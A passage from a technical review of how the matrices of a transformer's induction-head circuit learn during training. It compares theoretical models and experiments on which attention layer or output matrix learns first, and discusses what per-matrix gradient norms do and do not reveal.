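In another comparison, the output tokens followed the ordinary bigram probabilities instead of a uniform distribution. $W_O^2$ and $W_K^2$ then stored their pairs less well, while $W_K^1$ did about as well as before. Bietti and colleagues suggest that $W_F$ already predicted many of these outputs, leaving less gradient for the circuit. Musat and colleagues later calculated this effect. $W_K^1$ may have been unaffected because looking one step back is useful whatever the output token is.

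### A more realistic architecture

To check whether the simplified model's behaviour depended on its frozen parts, Bietti and colleagues trained every parameter, including the embeddings. They also replaced $W_F$ with a two-layer nonlinear network (an MLP) and added layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each block. Loss, accuracy and recall probes behaved much as before.

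Their calculation for a simple case suggests why normalisation matters little at first. Normalising a matrix's output removes the part of each update that points along the current output. With random weights, that output is nearly at right angles to every output embedding, so normalisation removes almost none of the useful update.

Extra heads make the matrices harder to identify. In a version with four heads per layer, one first-layer head did most of the attending to the previous token, but several second-layer heads shared the induction behaviour, so there was no single $W_K^2$ to compare with $W_K^1$ in learning time. The attention maps came from a trained model, so they don't show which layer learned first.

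In a full transformer, a head can also change where it attends without its key-query matrix changing. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze all query and key matrices at random values and trained everything else. The model still formed induction heads. Its accuracy at retrieving the value paired with a key was 97%, compared with 100% for an ordinary transformer. When they fixed the attention weights themselves, so that they no longer depended on the input, accuracy fell to 11%.

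Attention scores depend on the key-query matrices and on the residual stream, which the embeddings and value matrices can change. In their freezing experiment, Bietti and colleagues kept the embeddings and value matrices fixed, so training could not change the attention scores through them. Their result that the circuit needs trained key-query matrices therefore applies to the simplified model, not to transformers in general.

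### Reddy's classification task

Reddy studied a task closer to the item-label task. Each sequence contained eight items, each followed by its label, and then a target item from the same class as at least one of the eight. The network had to choose the target's label from 32 possibilities, either by memorising each class's label or by reading the label from the context. To measure the circuit, Reddy used some sequences with new classes and random labels, so the network could find the target's label only in the context. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier.

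Accuracy on new classes rose slowly at first, and then jumped. Reddy followed four progress measures:

- how much each token attends to the previous one in the first layer
- how much the target attends to the correct label in the second layer
- how much the target attends to all the labels in its context
- how often the network predicts a label that appears in the context

The last two measures rose during the slow phase. The network had learned to pick one of the eight labels in the context, which raises accuracy from 1/32 towards 1/8. The other two measures, which track the circuit's two heads, rose together at the jump. Judged by working behaviour, the output therefore learned before attention did, but the measures showed no order between the two attention layers.

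To find out what the jump requires, Reddy replaced the attention layers with a model that has three trainable numbers. They control attention to the previous token, matching between the target and copied items, and a general preference for labels over items. With a trained classifier on top, this model showed the same jump. The jump still occurred when Reddy fixed the preference for labels at zero, so the circuit doesn't depend on learning that preference first.

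### Why the transition is abrupt

Reddy explained the jump with a still simpler model, which also has three numbers but replaces the preference for labels with the strength of the classifier. In the letters used for the item-label task, $\alpha$ is the first layer's score for the previous token and $\beta$ is the strength of the second layer's match. $\gamma$ measures how well the classifier is aligned with the label embeddings. With $N$ pairs in the context and $M$ possible labels, the loss is

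$$L = \ln\Big(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-z} + (M-N)\,e^{-z'}\Big),$$

$$z = \gamma\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad z' = \gamma\,\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad y = \beta a, \qquad a = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+N} .$$

Here $z$ is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the context, and $z'$ is its lead over labels that are not in the context. $y$ is the second layer's score for the correct label, and it depends on both attention layers.

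If all three numbers start at zero, only $\gamma$ has a gradient at first. It grows at a rate of $(M-N)/\big(M(2N+1)\big)$, or 0.044 for 8 pairs and 32 labels, because favouring any label in the context already beats guessing. The gradients of $\beta$ and $\alpha$ depend on the other numbers as in the item-label model, so $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ again initially grow as $t$, $t^2$ and $t^4$. The relation $\dot\alpha = \beta(1-a)\dot\beta$ also carries over exactly, because the second-layer score is $\beta a$ in both models.

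When these equations are integrated from zero, $\gamma$ passes 1/2 at about $t = 11$, $\beta$ at about $t = 60$ and $\alpha$ at about $t = 80$. The loss drops steeply at around $t = 100$. The drop is steep because one softmax is nested inside another, which produces the same feedback between the layers as in the item-label model.

This also explains why attention measurements don't show which matrix learns first. When $\beta$ passes 1/2, the target's attention to the correct label has risen only from 5.9% to 6.2%. Even when $W_K^2$ is well ahead of $W_K^1$, its head can't focus on the correct label until the first layer supplies a clear tag. Similarly, in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), the attention scores of both heads in a small two-layer transformer rose together as the loss dropped, around step 200. This shows when the circuit started working, but not which key-query matrix moved first.

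Reddy also tested whether the slow phase matters by setting $M = N$, so that every context contained every label exactly once. Picking a label from the context is then no better than guessing, and the starting gradient of $\gamma$ is zero. With the reduced attention model, only two of six runs learned the circuit, while the others settled slowly into a worse solution. The full network also failed to learn it reliably. Snell and colleagues saw similar failures when every input contained the same 40 words. Together, these results are good evidence that early learning at the output helps the attention layers learn, and doesn't merely happen first.

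### A first layer with a gradient of its own

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) later found that $\beta$ grows faster than $\alpha$ even when both start growing at the same time. They trained transformers on sequences of ten states, where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The transition probabilities differ between sequences, so the model has to estimate them from the context. During training, it first predicts from how often each state has occurred, then switches abruptly to an induction circuit that uses pairs of neighbouring states.

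They reduced the transformer to a few parameters using the symmetry of the task. During the plateau before the jump, for sequences of length $T$, the two attention parameters grow at approximately

$$\dot\beta \approx \frac{I\,H_T}{3T}, \qquad \dot\alpha \approx \frac{F}{3T}, \qquad H_T = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1T .$$

$I$ and $F$ are constants that depend on the transition probabilities. In that setting, $F$ is about 0.08 and $I$ is similar by a rough estimate. $\beta$ therefore grows faster by a factor of about $H_T$, which is 7.5 for $T = 1{,}024$.

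Here $\alpha$ can grow without $\beta$ growing first because the first layer's output also reaches the prediction directly. In these sequences, the next state is slightly more likely than average to be the one before the current state, so attending one step back helps a little even without an induction head. When Gibson and colleagues removed this advantage by resampling the second-to-last state, $\beta$ still grew in proportion to $t$, but $\alpha$ grew as $t^2$, as expected if $\alpha$'s gradient comes only through $\beta$.

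These measurements track parameter values, so they come closest to measuring how the weights move. They support the claim that $W_K^2$ learns before $W_K^1$, but only in the sense that $W_K^2$ learns faster. The stricter claim, that the first layer gets no gradient until the second has learned, holds only if the first layer has no other way to improve the prediction.

### Clamping parts of the circuit

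Singh and colleagues supplied parts of the circuit in finished form from the start of training and measured how quickly the rest learned. Each sequence had two labeled images, followed by a query image from one of the two classes. There were 50 image classes and five labels, with labels assigned to classes at random in each sequence. The model was a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer, trained with Adam.

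Without any intervention, accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while because the model gave equal weight to the two labels in the context. This plateau corresponds to Reddy's slow phase. The loss then dropped sharply as induction heads formed. The model had learned to output labels from the context before it could tell which one was correct, so its behaviour agrees with the top-down order.

For the interventions, Singh and colleagues kept only one second-layer head active and clamped activations, replacing them with the values a finished circuit would produce. Fixing weights instead would have been less reliable. When they gave a new model the first layer of a trained one, the second layer learned much faster if both models had started from the same random weights, because the directions of each trained first layer's output depended on its starting weights.

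| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Whole first layer | Second-layer match and copy | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copy | Match, in both layers | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
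| First layer and copy | Second-layer match | Nearly exponential decline |
| Match, in both layers | Copy | Smooth exponential decline |

Perfect attention to the previous token hardly helped by itself, because the model still had to learn to copy that token and to read the copy in the second layer. The model learned each of the three parts (the first layer, the second-layer match and the copy to the output) quickly once the other two were in place. The long plateau therefore comes mainly from the parts' dependence on each other, rather than from one slow part.

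The durations are only a rough guide to which part is hardest, because each clamp changed more than the part it replaced. Clamping the first layer also separated its output from the original tokens, which makes that output easier to read than in a real residual stream. The copy clamp turned the head's attention scores directly into output logits, which removed a softmax as well as the need to learn copying.

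The clamping results are consistent with the top-down order but don't test it. Singh and colleagues reproduced similar curves by fitting a product of three vectors. When all three start near zero, each learns slowly while the others are small, and supplying two of them turns the plateau into an exponential decline. Because the three vectors play identical roles, this pattern can arise even when no component learns first.

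They also took checkpoints from ordinary training and measured how well each would perform if its second-layer attention were perfect. By this measure, copying improved sooner than a larger part of the circuit. But that part includes copying, so it could hardly have finished earlier.

Which part causes a delay depends on the data. More image classes slowed only the second-layer match, while more labels slowed only the copy. This is stronger evidence than the recall probes, because Singh and colleagues trained each part with the others already working. It also supports Bietti and colleagues' explanation that $W_K^2$ learns more slowly when it must recognise more triggers. The effect of more labels fits the formula for $W_O^2$, in which the first step stores each pair with a strength inversely proportional to the number of possible answers.

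Three of the first layer's eight heads attended to the previous token and mainly helped with matching. The other five mostly helped with copying. When Singh and colleagues removed the output of these five but kept the second layer's attention patterns intact, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 34%. Forcing all eight heads to attend to the previous token from the start severely slowed learning. First-layer key-query matrices can therefore learn useful attention patterns unrelated to the previous-token head, and their gradients will reflect that learning too.

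## Models in which the order changes

The top-down order depends on the initial weights and on which matrices are trained. In some models of the same circuit, the first attention layer learns before the second. In simpler attention models, output and attention can grow together. Most of these differences arise because the gradient of each matrix in a product contains the other matrices as factors, so a matrix learns early if the others start out nonzero and aligned with their targets.

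### Three factors and two starting points

Suppose the circuit's effect on the prediction is the product of three strengths. As before, $\gamma$ stands for the output matrix, $\beta$ for the second layer's match and $\alpha$ for the previous-token head. With the loss $\tfrac12(1-\alpha\beta\gamma)^2$, gradient flow gives

$$\dot\gamma = (1-\alpha\beta\gamma)\,\alpha\beta, \qquad \dot\beta = (1-\alpha\beta\gamma)\,\alpha\gamma, \qquad \dot\alpha = (1-\alpha\beta\gamma)\,\beta\gamma .$$

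If $\gamma$ starts at 0 and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both start at 0.5, $\gamma$ initially grows at a rate of 0.25 while the other two do not change. By the time $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have reached 0.6, $\gamma$ has risen to 0.33.

If $\alpha$ starts at 0 and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ start at 0.5, the starting values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are swapped from the previous example, so the previous-token head learns first. If all three start at zero, none of them ever changes.

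The signs of the partners also affect which way a weight moves. With $\gamma = 0$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = -0.5$, the gradient pushes $\gamma$ below zero, away from its target. This is why a random $W_O^2$ is as likely to push $W_K^2$ away from its target as toward it.

A transformer with all three matrices at zero can still learn because the softmax gives nonzero attention weights even when all scores are equal. In the item-label model of Muşat and colleagues, equal scores already give the right label and its item a small share of attention, so $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are the only parameters that cannot grow until others have.

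Freezing a matrix at a useful value removes one of these waits. Three of the models below fix the output matrix in its finished form, so they can show which of the two attention layers learns first, but not whether the output matrix learns before both.

### In-context Markov chains

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on Markov chains, usually with two or three states. Gibson and colleagues also used Markov chains. An induction head can estimate each sequence's transition probabilities by averaging the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

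For the theory, they removed the softmax and fixed the output. The score of state $i$ at position $p$ is then

$$f_i = \sum_{t=1}^{p} \mathbb{1}\{x_t = i\}\sum_{j=1}^{t} v_j\; W_K^2(x_p,\, x_{t-j+1}) .$$

The vector $v$ is the first attention layer. Its entry $v_1$ is the weight on the current token, $v_2$ is the weight on the previous token, and so on. $W_K^2$ has one entry for each pair of states. If $W_K^2$ is the identity and the only nonzero entry of $v$ is $v_2 = 1$, the score counts how often $i$ followed the current state, as an induction head should. If every entry of $W_K^2$ is 1 and only $v_1$ is nonzero, the score counts how often $i$ occurred. This is the unigram solution, which ignores the order of the tokens.

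Both layers start with every entry equal to the same small constant $c$. Since neither is zero, both move at the first step. For two states and sequences of length $T$, the leading terms of the changes are

$$\Delta W_K^2 \approx \frac{c\,\eta\,T^2}{6}\begin{pmatrix}0.045 & 0.011\\ 0.011 & 0.045\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta v_j \approx 0.114\;\frac{c\,\eta\,(T-j+1)^2}{2T} .$$

The diagonal of $W_K^2$ grows about four times as fast as its other entries, so the second layer is already moving towards the identity. The first layer has learned nothing useful. For $T = 100$, $v_1$ rises by $5.7\,c\eta$ and $v_2$ by $5.6\,c\eta$, which is a slight preference for the wrong token.

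### Why the first layer needs the second

At the second step, one can split $W_K^2$ into a constant part and an extra amount on the diagonal. The constant part gives $v$ the same uninformative gradient as before. In long sequences, the extra diagonal amount adds a pull on $v_j$ proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{l} \pi_l^2\,\Big(\sum_i P_{li}\,(P^{\,j-1})_{li} - \tfrac12\Big),$$

where $\pi_l$ is the frequency of state $l$ and $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities. The inner sum is the chance that the next token equals the token found $j-1$ steps after an earlier occurrence of the current state. This average is 0.125 for the previous token ($j=2$), 0.102 for the current token and about 0.089 for the token two places back. So $v_2$ gets the strongest pull and becomes the largest entry after the second step.

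The pull is also proportional to the extra amount on the diagonal, so nothing would favour the previous token if $W_K^2$ had stayed uniform. This holds even if no matrix starts at exactly zero.

During training, the first layer also temporarily attends more to tokens an odd number of positions back, although only the token one position back is useful. In a chain that usually switches between two states, state 1 is usually followed by state 2 after one or three steps, but by state 1 after two. In a chain that usually stays in the same state, state 1 is usually followed by state 1 at all three distances. Looking back three tokens therefore gives the right tendency for both kinds of chain, while looking back two helps with the second kind but misleads with the first. The effect weakens with distance because the current state depends less on states further back.

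Edelman and colleagues saw the same alternating pattern in real two-layer transformers, shortly before the second drop in loss. Since the pattern follows from the two-step calculation, this is good evidence that the minimal model describes part of how the first layer learns.

In the minimal model, the second layer learns the right solution first, but Edelman and colleagues describe the transformer experiments as less conclusive about the order. As in the experiments by Gibson and colleagues, the transformers relied on state frequencies before they switched to the induction solution, in this case after a long plateau. The calculation suggests that this happens because the early preference for $v_1$ pushes the model towards the unigram solution while $W_K^2$ is still nearly uniform.

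To test whether this detour slows learning, they changed the training data so that state frequencies no longer helped with prediction. The transformers then learned faster, even when tested on the original distribution. In the theory, the term that strongly favours $v_1$ disappears if all states are equally common.

Edelman and colleagues also proved that two training steps can reach the induction solution, but their proof uses different data for each step. The second step uses only chains whose two states are equally common and whose transition probabilities are close to one half. The step sizes also differ, and weight decay erases the old weights. The proof therefore relies on a favourable schedule and doesn't describe an ordinary training run.

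### Training the first attention layer first

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, by Nichani, Damian and Lee, the attention layers learn in the reverse order. Each position in the task's sequences has at most one parent, an earlier position whose token determines the probabilities of the token at the later position. The parents are the same in every sequence, but the transition probabilities change. A Markov chain is the special case in which each position's parent is the position just before it.

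Their reduced model has a fixed output, which returns the tokens that the second layer retrieves. $W_K^1$ contains only scores between positions and starts at zero. $W_K^2$ starts at $\beta_0$ times the identity, where $\beta_0$ is small and positive, so it already holds the right pattern at low strength. Training then has two stages:

1. Gradient descent trains $W_K^1$ while $W_K^2$ stays fixed.
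2. Gradient descent trains $W_K^2$ while $W_K^1$ stays fixed.

To see what the first stage learns, suppose position $i$ attends a little more to position $j$. In sequences where the token at $j$ equals the last token, this makes $i$ a better match for the query. The second layer then attends more to $i$, by an amount proportional to $\beta_0$, and the model predicts the token at $i$ with higher probability.

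The benefit depends on how often that token is the right answer. With nearly even attention in the second layer, the model gives each token $s'$ a probability close to its frequency $\mu(s')$. Under cross-entropy, raising this probability is worth $1/\mu(s')$ per unit when $s'$ is correct. If the last token is $s$, that happens with probability $\pi(s'|s)$. Averaged over the data, the gradient for attending from $i$ to $j$ is thus proportional to $\beta_0\, g_{ij}$, apart from the usual softmax factor, with

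$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s'|s)}{\mu(s')}\; P(x_j = s,\; x_i = s')\Big] - 1 .$$

If $j$ is the parent of $i$, the joint probability is $\mu(s)\,\pi(s'|s)$, and the formula becomes

$$g_{i,\text{parent}} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\mu(s)\,\pi(s'|s)^2}{\mu(s')}\Big] - 1 .$$

This is the $\chi^2$ mutual information between the two tokens, which measures how dependent they are. By the data processing inequality, a token can't carry more information about $x_i$ than the parent through which it influences $x_i$. Nichani and colleagues use this to show that $g_{ij}$ is largest at the parent, so $W_K^1$ learns to attend there.

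Suppose a two-state chain stays in its current state with probability 0.8 in half of the sequences and 0.2 in the other half. For the previous token, $g$ is 0.36 in both kinds of sequence. For the token two places back, it is 0.216 in one kind and −0.216 in the other, so it averages to zero. For the token three places back, it is 0.13. This gradient shows the same preference for odd distances that Edelman and colleagues observed.

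For a Markov chain, the first layer puts all but about $1/T$ of its attention on the previous token by the end of stage 1. The predictions are still poor because $\beta_0$ is too small to focus the second layer's attention. During stage 2, the strength of $W_K^2$ grows to the order of $\ln T$, and the loss approaches its minimum.

This theorem is consistent with the top-down result. The gradient of $W_K^1$ contains the factor $\beta_0$, so with $\beta_0 = 0$ the first stage would never begin. The first layer can learn first because the output starts complete, the second layer starts aligned, and the schedule then keeps the second layer fixed. When Gibson and colleagues trained both layers together on Markov chains, the second layer's match grew faster.

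The full model, with all its weights trainable, ended up with the same weight pattern as the reduced one, but the final weights don't show the order in which they were learned.

### Three stages for several parents

*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to n-gram data, where a token may depend on several earlier ones. The first attention layer has one head for each distance in a short window. A feed-forward layer then selects which of the copied tokens to compare. The second attention layer has a single trainable number $a$, the strength of the match, and the output is again fixed.

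The feed-forward layer has a weight $c_S$ for every small set $S$ of distances. The second layer's score for a position is approximately $a$ times

$$\sum_S p_S\;\mathbb{1}\{\text{the earlier tokens match on } S\}, \qquad p_S = \frac{c_S^2}{\sum_{S'} c_{S'}^2} .$$

So $p_S$ is the share of the comparison that depends on $S$. Training has three stages, each of which changes one block:

1. The feed-forward weights learn which set to compare. The share of the best set approaches 1 exponentially fast.
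2. The first attention layer learns to copy the tokens in that set. The remaining error falls roughly in inverse proportion to time.
3. The second attention layer raises $a$, with growth that speeds up at first and later slows down.

The best set maximises a version of the mutual information that penalises larger sets, which match less often in a finite context. When there is only one parent, the method selects it and recovers the result of Nichani and colleagues.

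Here too, the starting values make the order possible. The theorem requires each head to start with a strong preference for its own distance, and $a$ to start small but positive. In the staged simulation, which had a window of three tokens, each head began with about 91% of its attention on its own distance. The first layer therefore started training with much of its function already in place.

Chen and colleagues expect the three stages to arise in joint training as well, because their rates of convergence differ so much. But convergence rates show which block finishes first, and a different block may start first. According to the formulas in the paper, the first attention layer's weights move at a rate proportional to $a$. The rate of $a$ itself contains no such factor. When $a$ is small, it is about

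$$\dot a \approx \sum_S p_S\, \tilde I(S),$$

where $\tilde I(S)$ is the penalised information in set $S$. If both attention layers trained together from a small $a$, the second would therefore start moving faster than the first, even though it comes last in the schedule.

Chen and colleagues ran a simulation in which everything trained at once, including the query, key and value matrices in the first layer. The true parents were the tokens one and two places back, but early in training the feed-forward layer mostly compared the tokens two and three places back. The correct set took over later, and the loss fell sharply. The correct set's share levelled off at about 0.6, with two other sets at about 0.2 each, whereas in the staged version it approached 1. The heads ended up attending mainly to the right positions, so joint training reached a similar solution without following the clean sequence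 of stages.

### Competition from a simpler pattern

*How Transformers Implement Induction Heads* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that has to learn an induction head alongside a simpler task. The simpler component of the target is a 4-gram rule that always returns the token two places before the last one. The other component is an induction head that averages the tokens following earlier tokens similar to the last one. The 4-gram component has $r$ times the weight of the induction component. Tokens are random Gaussian numbers, and the loss is the squared error.

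Training again follows a schedule, which makes the first layer learn before the second. Only the first layer's position parameter changes until that layer copies the previous token exactly. This parameter then stays fixed while the second layer trains. All parameters start at the same small value $\varepsilon$, because at exactly zero every gradient would vanish.

What Wang and colleagues prove concerns the second layer, where one head learns the 4-gram rule and another learns the induction rule. Training goes through four phases:

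1. **Partial learning.** In a short time that doesn't grow with the sequence length $T$, the 4-gram loss falls by at least 99%, while at least 99% of the induction loss remains.
2. **Plateau.** The induction loss hardly changes for a long time.
3. **Emergence.** The induction loss falls to 1% of its earlier value.
4. **Convergence.** Both losses approach zero, the 4-gram loss at least as fast as $1/t$ and the induction loss exponentially.

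The plateau lasts for a time proportional to

$$\frac{(1+r)^2\;T\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{w_*^2},$$

where $w_*$ sets how strongly the target induction head prefers similar tokens. The formula reflects two causes of the sharp transition.

The order depends partly on how many parameters are multiplied together. A single parameter determines which position the 4-gram head attends to, and it moves at a steady speed from the start. The induction head's attention score contains the product of a query weight and a key weight. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so both grow exponentially from their initial value $\varepsilon$, which takes time proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore doubles the length of the plateau. If a single parameter replaced the product, it would grow at a steady rate and the time would no longer depend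 on $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

The second cause is the size of each component. The induction rule averages over about $T$ random tokens, which makes its output small. At the start, its share of the loss is smaller than the 4-gram rule's by a factor of about $r^2T$. This smaller share produces a smaller gradient, which is why the length of the plateau includes a factor of $T$.

In the item-label model, the untrained first layer made faint copies, which added a second factor of the context length. The first layer here already makes perfect copies, which fits the linear dependence.

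Inside the induction head, the output still learns before attention. With query and key weights near zero, the head averages all tokens, and its value weight $w_V$ follows approximately

$$\dot w_V \approx \frac{1}{T}\Big(\frac{1}{1+r} - w_V\Big).$$

It settles within a time of order $T$, while the query and key weights take about $(1+r)^2\ln(1/\varepsilon)/w_*^2$ times as long. The schedule can make the first layer learn before the second, but within the second layer the value weight is still the one multiplied by a nonzero factor, because the softmax starts by spreading attention evenly.

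### Separate key and query matrices

Most of the theory merges the key and query matrices of a layer into one, but real transformers train them separately. Zhang, Singh and colleagues, in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, compared the two versions in a single attention layer without a softmax. Each context contains pairs $(x_n, y_n)$ related by a linear rule, and the model must apply that rule to a new input $x_q$. With $h$ for the average of $y_n x_n$ over the context, the predictions are

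$$\hat y_{\text{merged}} = \sum_i v_i\; h^\top U_i\, x_q, \qquad \hat y_{\text{separate}} = \sum_i v_i\; h^\top k_i\, q_i^\top x_q ,$$

where $i$ runs over the heads, $v_i$ is a value weight and $U_i$ is a merged key-query matrix. In the simplest separate version, a key vector $k_i$ and a query vector $q_i$ replace that matrix.

The merged model is a product of two factors and behaves like a two-layer linear network. Gradient flow can stop only at zero or at the best solution, so the loss has one plateau and one abrupt drop. The separate model is a product of three factors, and gradient flow can stop at exponentially many points. When its weights start small, its loss falls in steps. The model first learns to use the direction in which the inputs vary most, then the direction in which they vary second most, and so on, with a plateau before each.

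Greater depth also slows the start of training. If all factors start equal to $\varepsilon$ and the constants are 1, two factors grow as $\dot x = x$ and reach 1 after a time of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Three factors grow as $\dot x = x^2$ and take $1/\varepsilon - 1$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these times are 4.6 and 99.

Linear attention also shows that the usual order depends heavily on the softmax. In the merged model with one head, gradient flow keeps $v^2 - \lVert U\rVert_F^2$ constant, where $v$ is the value weight and $U$ is the merged key-query matrix. If both start small, they stay almost equal in size throughout training, so neither learns first. Without a softmax, a head with zero scores outputs zero instead of an even average over the tokens, so the value weight has nothing to learn from.

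With a softmax and separate matrices, attention falls even further behind. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) studies a layer of softmax attention followed by a two-layer feed-forward network, trained to classify sequences into two classes. All weights start as Gaussian random numbers of size $\varepsilon$.

At first, attention is almost even, and the output is a product of the value matrix and two feed-forward matrices, so it is of order $\varepsilon^3$. The attention scores contain both the query and the key matrix and are of order $\varepsilon^2$, so they change the output only at order $\varepsilon^5$. Differentiating with respect to a matrix removes one factor of $\varepsilon$, so the value and feed-forward matrices get gradients of order $\varepsilon^2$, and the query and key matrices get gradients of order $\varepsilon^4$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the query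 and key gradients are about 10,000 times smaller.

In this first stage, the value matrix aligns with the difference between the summed inputs of the two classes. The first step on $W_O^2$ likewise depended on differences between averages of the context. The query and key matrices begin to change noticeably only in a second stage, when the other weights have nearly settled. They then approach low-rank matrices.

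Chen and Luo saw both stages in experiments with one-layer and multi-layer transformers, but their proofs are less complete. The early difference in gradient size follows from small initial weights alone. Their proof that the value matrix aligns requires a condition they checked only in experiments, and their analysis of the second stage assumes the other weights have nearly stopped changing. The theory supports the output side learning before attention in a model with one attention layer, but it can't show which of two attention layers learns first.

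The table compares these models with the two that gave the top-down order.

| Model | Initialisation | Trained blocks | Order | Proved or imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues, three-step theorem | All three matrices at zero | $W_O^2$, $W_K^2$, $W_K^1$ | Output, second attention layer, first attention layer | Imposed by the schedule |
| Muşat and colleagues, item-label model | All three strengths at zero | One strength for each matrix, together | Output, second attention layer, first attention layer | Proved for joint training |
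| Edelman and colleagues | Every entry equal to a small constant | Both attention layers, together; output fixed | Useful gradient reaches the second layer first, then the first | Proved for two steps and two states |
| *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* | First layer at zero, second at a small multiple of the identity | One attention layer at a time; output fixed | First attention layer, second attention layer | Imposed by the schedule |
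| Chen and colleagues, n-gram data | Heads already prefer their own distances; small positive $a$ | One block at a time; output fixed | Feed-forward layer, first attention layer, second attention layer | Imposed; joint training did not follow it cleanly |
| Wang and colleagues | All parameters at the same small value | First layer, then second layer | First layer before second; 4-gram rule before induction rule | Layers imposed; rules proved |
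| Zhang and colleagues, merged version | Small weights, no softmax | Value and key-query weights, together | Both grow together | Proved |
| Chen and Luo | Small random weights | All matrices, together | Value and feed-forward matrices, then query and key matrices | First stage proved for small weights; second needs an assumption |

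## What a per-matrix gradient norm does and does not measure

The learning orders predicted so far describe either the gradient signal or the growth of a parameter, whereas a training log usually records the gradient norm. In the simplest models the norm follows the signal exactly, but in an ordinary transformer, sampling noise, the architecture and even the choice of units for the weights can change which matrix has the larger norm.

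### Three parts of a measured gradient

Let $\hat G$ be minus the gradient that a batch of $B$ sequences gives for a matrix with target memory $W_*$. It is the sum of three parts:

$$\hat G = g\,\frac{W_*}{\lVert W_*\rVert_F} + R + Z .$$

The first part is the signal $g$, pointing along the target memory. $R$ is the rest of the population gradient, at right angles to the target, and may improve predictions in ways unrelated to induction. $Z$ is the noise from using a finite batch. It averages to zero, a standard assumption that Tomihari and Sato (2025), in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization*, also make. The cross terms therefore drop out of the expected squared norm:

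$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat G\rVert_F^2 = g^2 + \lVert R\rVert_F^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B} .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one sequence's gradient, summed over all entries of the matrix. $B$ counts sequences, not tokens, because tokens in the same sequence are not independent.

Suppose an output matrix and a key-query matrix have these values:

| | Output matrix | Key-query matrix |
|---|---|---|
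| Signal $g$ | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Rest of the population gradient | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Noise $\sigma$ for one sequence | 2 | 16 |
| Norm with 256 sequences | 0.34 | 1.08 |
| Norm with 65,536 sequences | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The output matrix has 15 times the signal of the key-query matrix but a smaller norm at both batch sizes. The larger batch removes most of the noise but does not change $R$.

One can calculate all three parts for the first step on $W_O^2$. The estimates here are for the one-trigger task with a vocabulary of $N = 65$, sequences of $T = 256$ and all matrices at zero, and they leave out position vectors and the first layer's output. The signal is about $1/(T\sqrt N)$, or 0.00048, and $R$ is negligible. The gradient from a single sequence has a norm of about $\sqrt{1/N + 1/T} \approx 0.14$, nearly 300 times the signal. In a batch of 512, the noise is still 13 times the signal, and it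 falls to the size of the signal only in a batch of about 80,000. At ordinary batch sizes, the gradient norm of $W_O^2$ at the first step would be almost the same even if the context contained no information about the answer.

Projecting the same gradient onto the target memory can work with a batch far too small for a meaningful norm, because the noise is spread across thousands of directions and the projection keeps only one. For a single sequence, the projected noise is about 0.00095, twice the signal. For 512 sequences, it is 0.00004, less than a tenth of the signal.

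### A model in which the norm follows the signal

In the three-parameter model of Muşat and colleagues, both $R$ and $Z$ are zero. Each trained block is a strength multiplied by a fixed pattern, either the identity or the swap matrix $M$. Both patterns have $D$ entries equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere. The population gradient of a block has the same pattern, with some value $c$ in place of each 1. By the chain rule, the gradient of the strength $\gamma$ is the sum of these entries, so

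$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma} = D\,c, \qquad \text{norm of the block's gradient} = \sqrt{D}\,|c| = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma}\right| .$$

The same holds for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. All three gradients shrink by the same factor $\sqrt D$, so the norms rank in the same order as the parameter gradients and later cross at the same points. With 50 pairs and $D = 100$, the norm for $\gamma$ starts at 0.002, while the norm for $\beta$ on the long plateau is about 0.00002.

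Even here, the gradient norm depends on whether one measures a block or a whole matrix. The full output layer has four trainable numbers. One of them multiplies the even average that the first head returns at the query, and its gradient at the first step equals that of $\gamma$. The gradient norm of the whole output matrix at that step is therefore $\sqrt2$ times that of the block in the circuit. $W_K^2$ has 12 trainable numbers, and the circuit uses only one of them.

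A real network departs from this model in most respects. Its weights start at random values, its batches are finite and its embeddings overlap. The same matrix is also used for predictions unrelated to repeated tokens, and all of those contribute to $R$. Matrices also differ in size, which affects their norms.

The architecture also makes gradient norms differ between matrices. Tomihari and Sato measured how unevenly gradient norms are distributed over the parameter blocks of RoBERTa, a transformer for analysing text. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all norms are equal and close to 1 if a few blocks account for nearly all of the total. At random initial weights, it was already 0.88 with layer normalisation before each sublayer and 0.94 with normalisation after it. In the pretrained model, gradients were smaller near the input than near the output. A reader could easily mistake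 this pattern for evidence that layers learn from the top down, but the model was being fine-tuned, long after its early training.

### Small key and query gradients on any task

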